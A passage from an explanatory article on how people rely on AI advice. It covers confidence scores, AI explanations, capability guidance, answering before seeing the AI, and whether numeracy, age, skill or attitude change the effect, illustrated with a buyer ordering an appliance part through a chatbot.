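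People could have made better use of the probabilities for the visual puzzles. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and had otherwise kept the person's answer.

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the answer themselves. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some had the full document, some saw passages a search tool had picked out, and some read another AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages let people work faster than the full document did, with about the same quality. People also worked quickly with the AI explanations, but they relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially with long answers.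 For the dishwasher, a line from the parts list would probably be more useful than an AI's explanation of why the part fits.

Designers can also tell people in advance what an AI does well and badly. In one preregistered experiment, uncertainty displays alone didn't improve decisions. When researchers added guidance about the AI's capabilities, people became better at relying on themselves when they should, and their final decisions improved somewhat. A note such as "often confuses older models in this range" would give the buyer a reason to doubt a particular answer. To write such notes, the developer would have to track where the chatbot fails, as Behzad and colleagues did with a decision tree.

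### Practice and answering first

Feedback may explain some of the differences between these experiments' results. Behzad and colleagues' participants found out after every case whether they had been right, and the confidence scores clearly affected what they did. Cao and colleagues gave no feedback, and their participants ignored the percentages. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that feedback made the difference, but Li and Steyvers showed in a task with coloured dots that people can learn to correct misleading scores when they see the right answers.

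A short practice session may not be enough to show users whether confidence scores are accurate. Suppose a chatbot's answers marked 90% are right only 75% of the time, and a new user sees five of them during practice. The chance that all five are right is $0.75^5$, or 24%, so about a quarter of users would start with no sign that the scores are too high. A longer record would help, and a company could collect one from all its users instead of making each of them learn from their own mistakes.

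Asking for the user's own answer first is meant to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which delaying the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. The benefit probably depends on whether the user has anything to go on. Suppose the choice is between two pumps, and the buyer reads the number on the old one, with a 90% chance of getting it right. The chatbot has an 85% chance, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

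$$\frac{0.90\times 0.85}{0.90\times 0.85+0.10\times 0.15}=0.98$$

which is above the 95% limit for the expensive part, so the buyer can order it without phoning. If they disagree, the chatbot's chance of being right falls to 39%, and the buyer should call. But if the buyer only guesses, agreement leaves the chance at 85%.

People tend not to change an answer when the AI agrees with it. In the skin-cancer experiment, participants' first answers matched the AI's in half of all cases. Participants then changed their answer only 2% of the time, and when they kept it, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100. Much of this rise was reasonable, although Cao and colleagues link such increases to confirmation bias. By their figures, a participant's first answer was right about 83% of the time when the AI agreed, compared with 53% overall.

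When the user and the AI were both wrong, people who saw no score became 13 points more confident, while those who saw the frequency became slightly less confident. Users who answer first therefore still need a good display, because a low score is their only warning when the AI repeats their mistake.

### Do displays work differently for different people?

Age, skill or attitude could affect how often someone follows an AI, whatever the display shows. They could also change how much a particular display helps, which statisticians call an interaction. Only an interaction would justify giving people different displays, but most of the available results concern general differences in reliance or accuracy.

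**Numeracy.** Cao and colleagues found that people who described themselves as more familiar with probability and statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with 2.3 times the odds of switching. This indicates greater reliance on the AI but doesn't establish better judgement, and the analysis didn't test whether familiarity made any of the displays more useful. Zukerman and Maruf came closer to testing this and found no significant effect of self-rated numeracy. In the experiment with capability guidance, an exploratory analysis suggested that performance was influenced by the difficulty and type of case rather than by numeracy.

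**Age.** In the skin-cancer experiment, each additional year of age was associated with 6% higher odds of switching to the AI's answer. Participants were 26 on average, so this is weak evidence about retired people. Behzad and colleagues' participants were 37 on average, and age had no significant effect on how often they followed the AI. Older participants scored slightly lower, by roughly three points for a 30-year age difference. They also rated the AI higher for understanding how the facts related to income, so attitudes toward an AI and reliance on it can differ.

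**Skill and subject knowledge.** In the income experiment, practice scores give a rough measure of skill. Each extra practice case that people got right was associated with almost four points more accuracy later. More skilled people had 27% higher odds of following right advice and 14% lower odds of following wrong advice with a low confidence score. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice with a high confidence score. These figures combine all the groups that had an AI, so they don't show which display suits skilled people best. McGrath and colleagues tentatively report that the effect of distributions may depend on expertise in both machine learning and the subject.

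**Prior attitude to AI.** In the skin-cancer experiment, neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it helped predict who would switch answers. People's confidence in their own first answer was a much better predictor. In research on delegation, how people compared the AI's abilities with their own affected whether they handed over a task more than it affected how well the task turned out.

Cao and colleagues suggest using such differences to personalize displays. That remains speculative, because they tested general differences in a small group of mostly young and educated people. An experiment that could support personalization would have to be much larger. To test whether a display helps older people more than younger ones, researchers must estimate its effect in each half of the sample and compare the two estimates. That comparison has twice the uncertainty of the overall effect, so detecting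 a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people.
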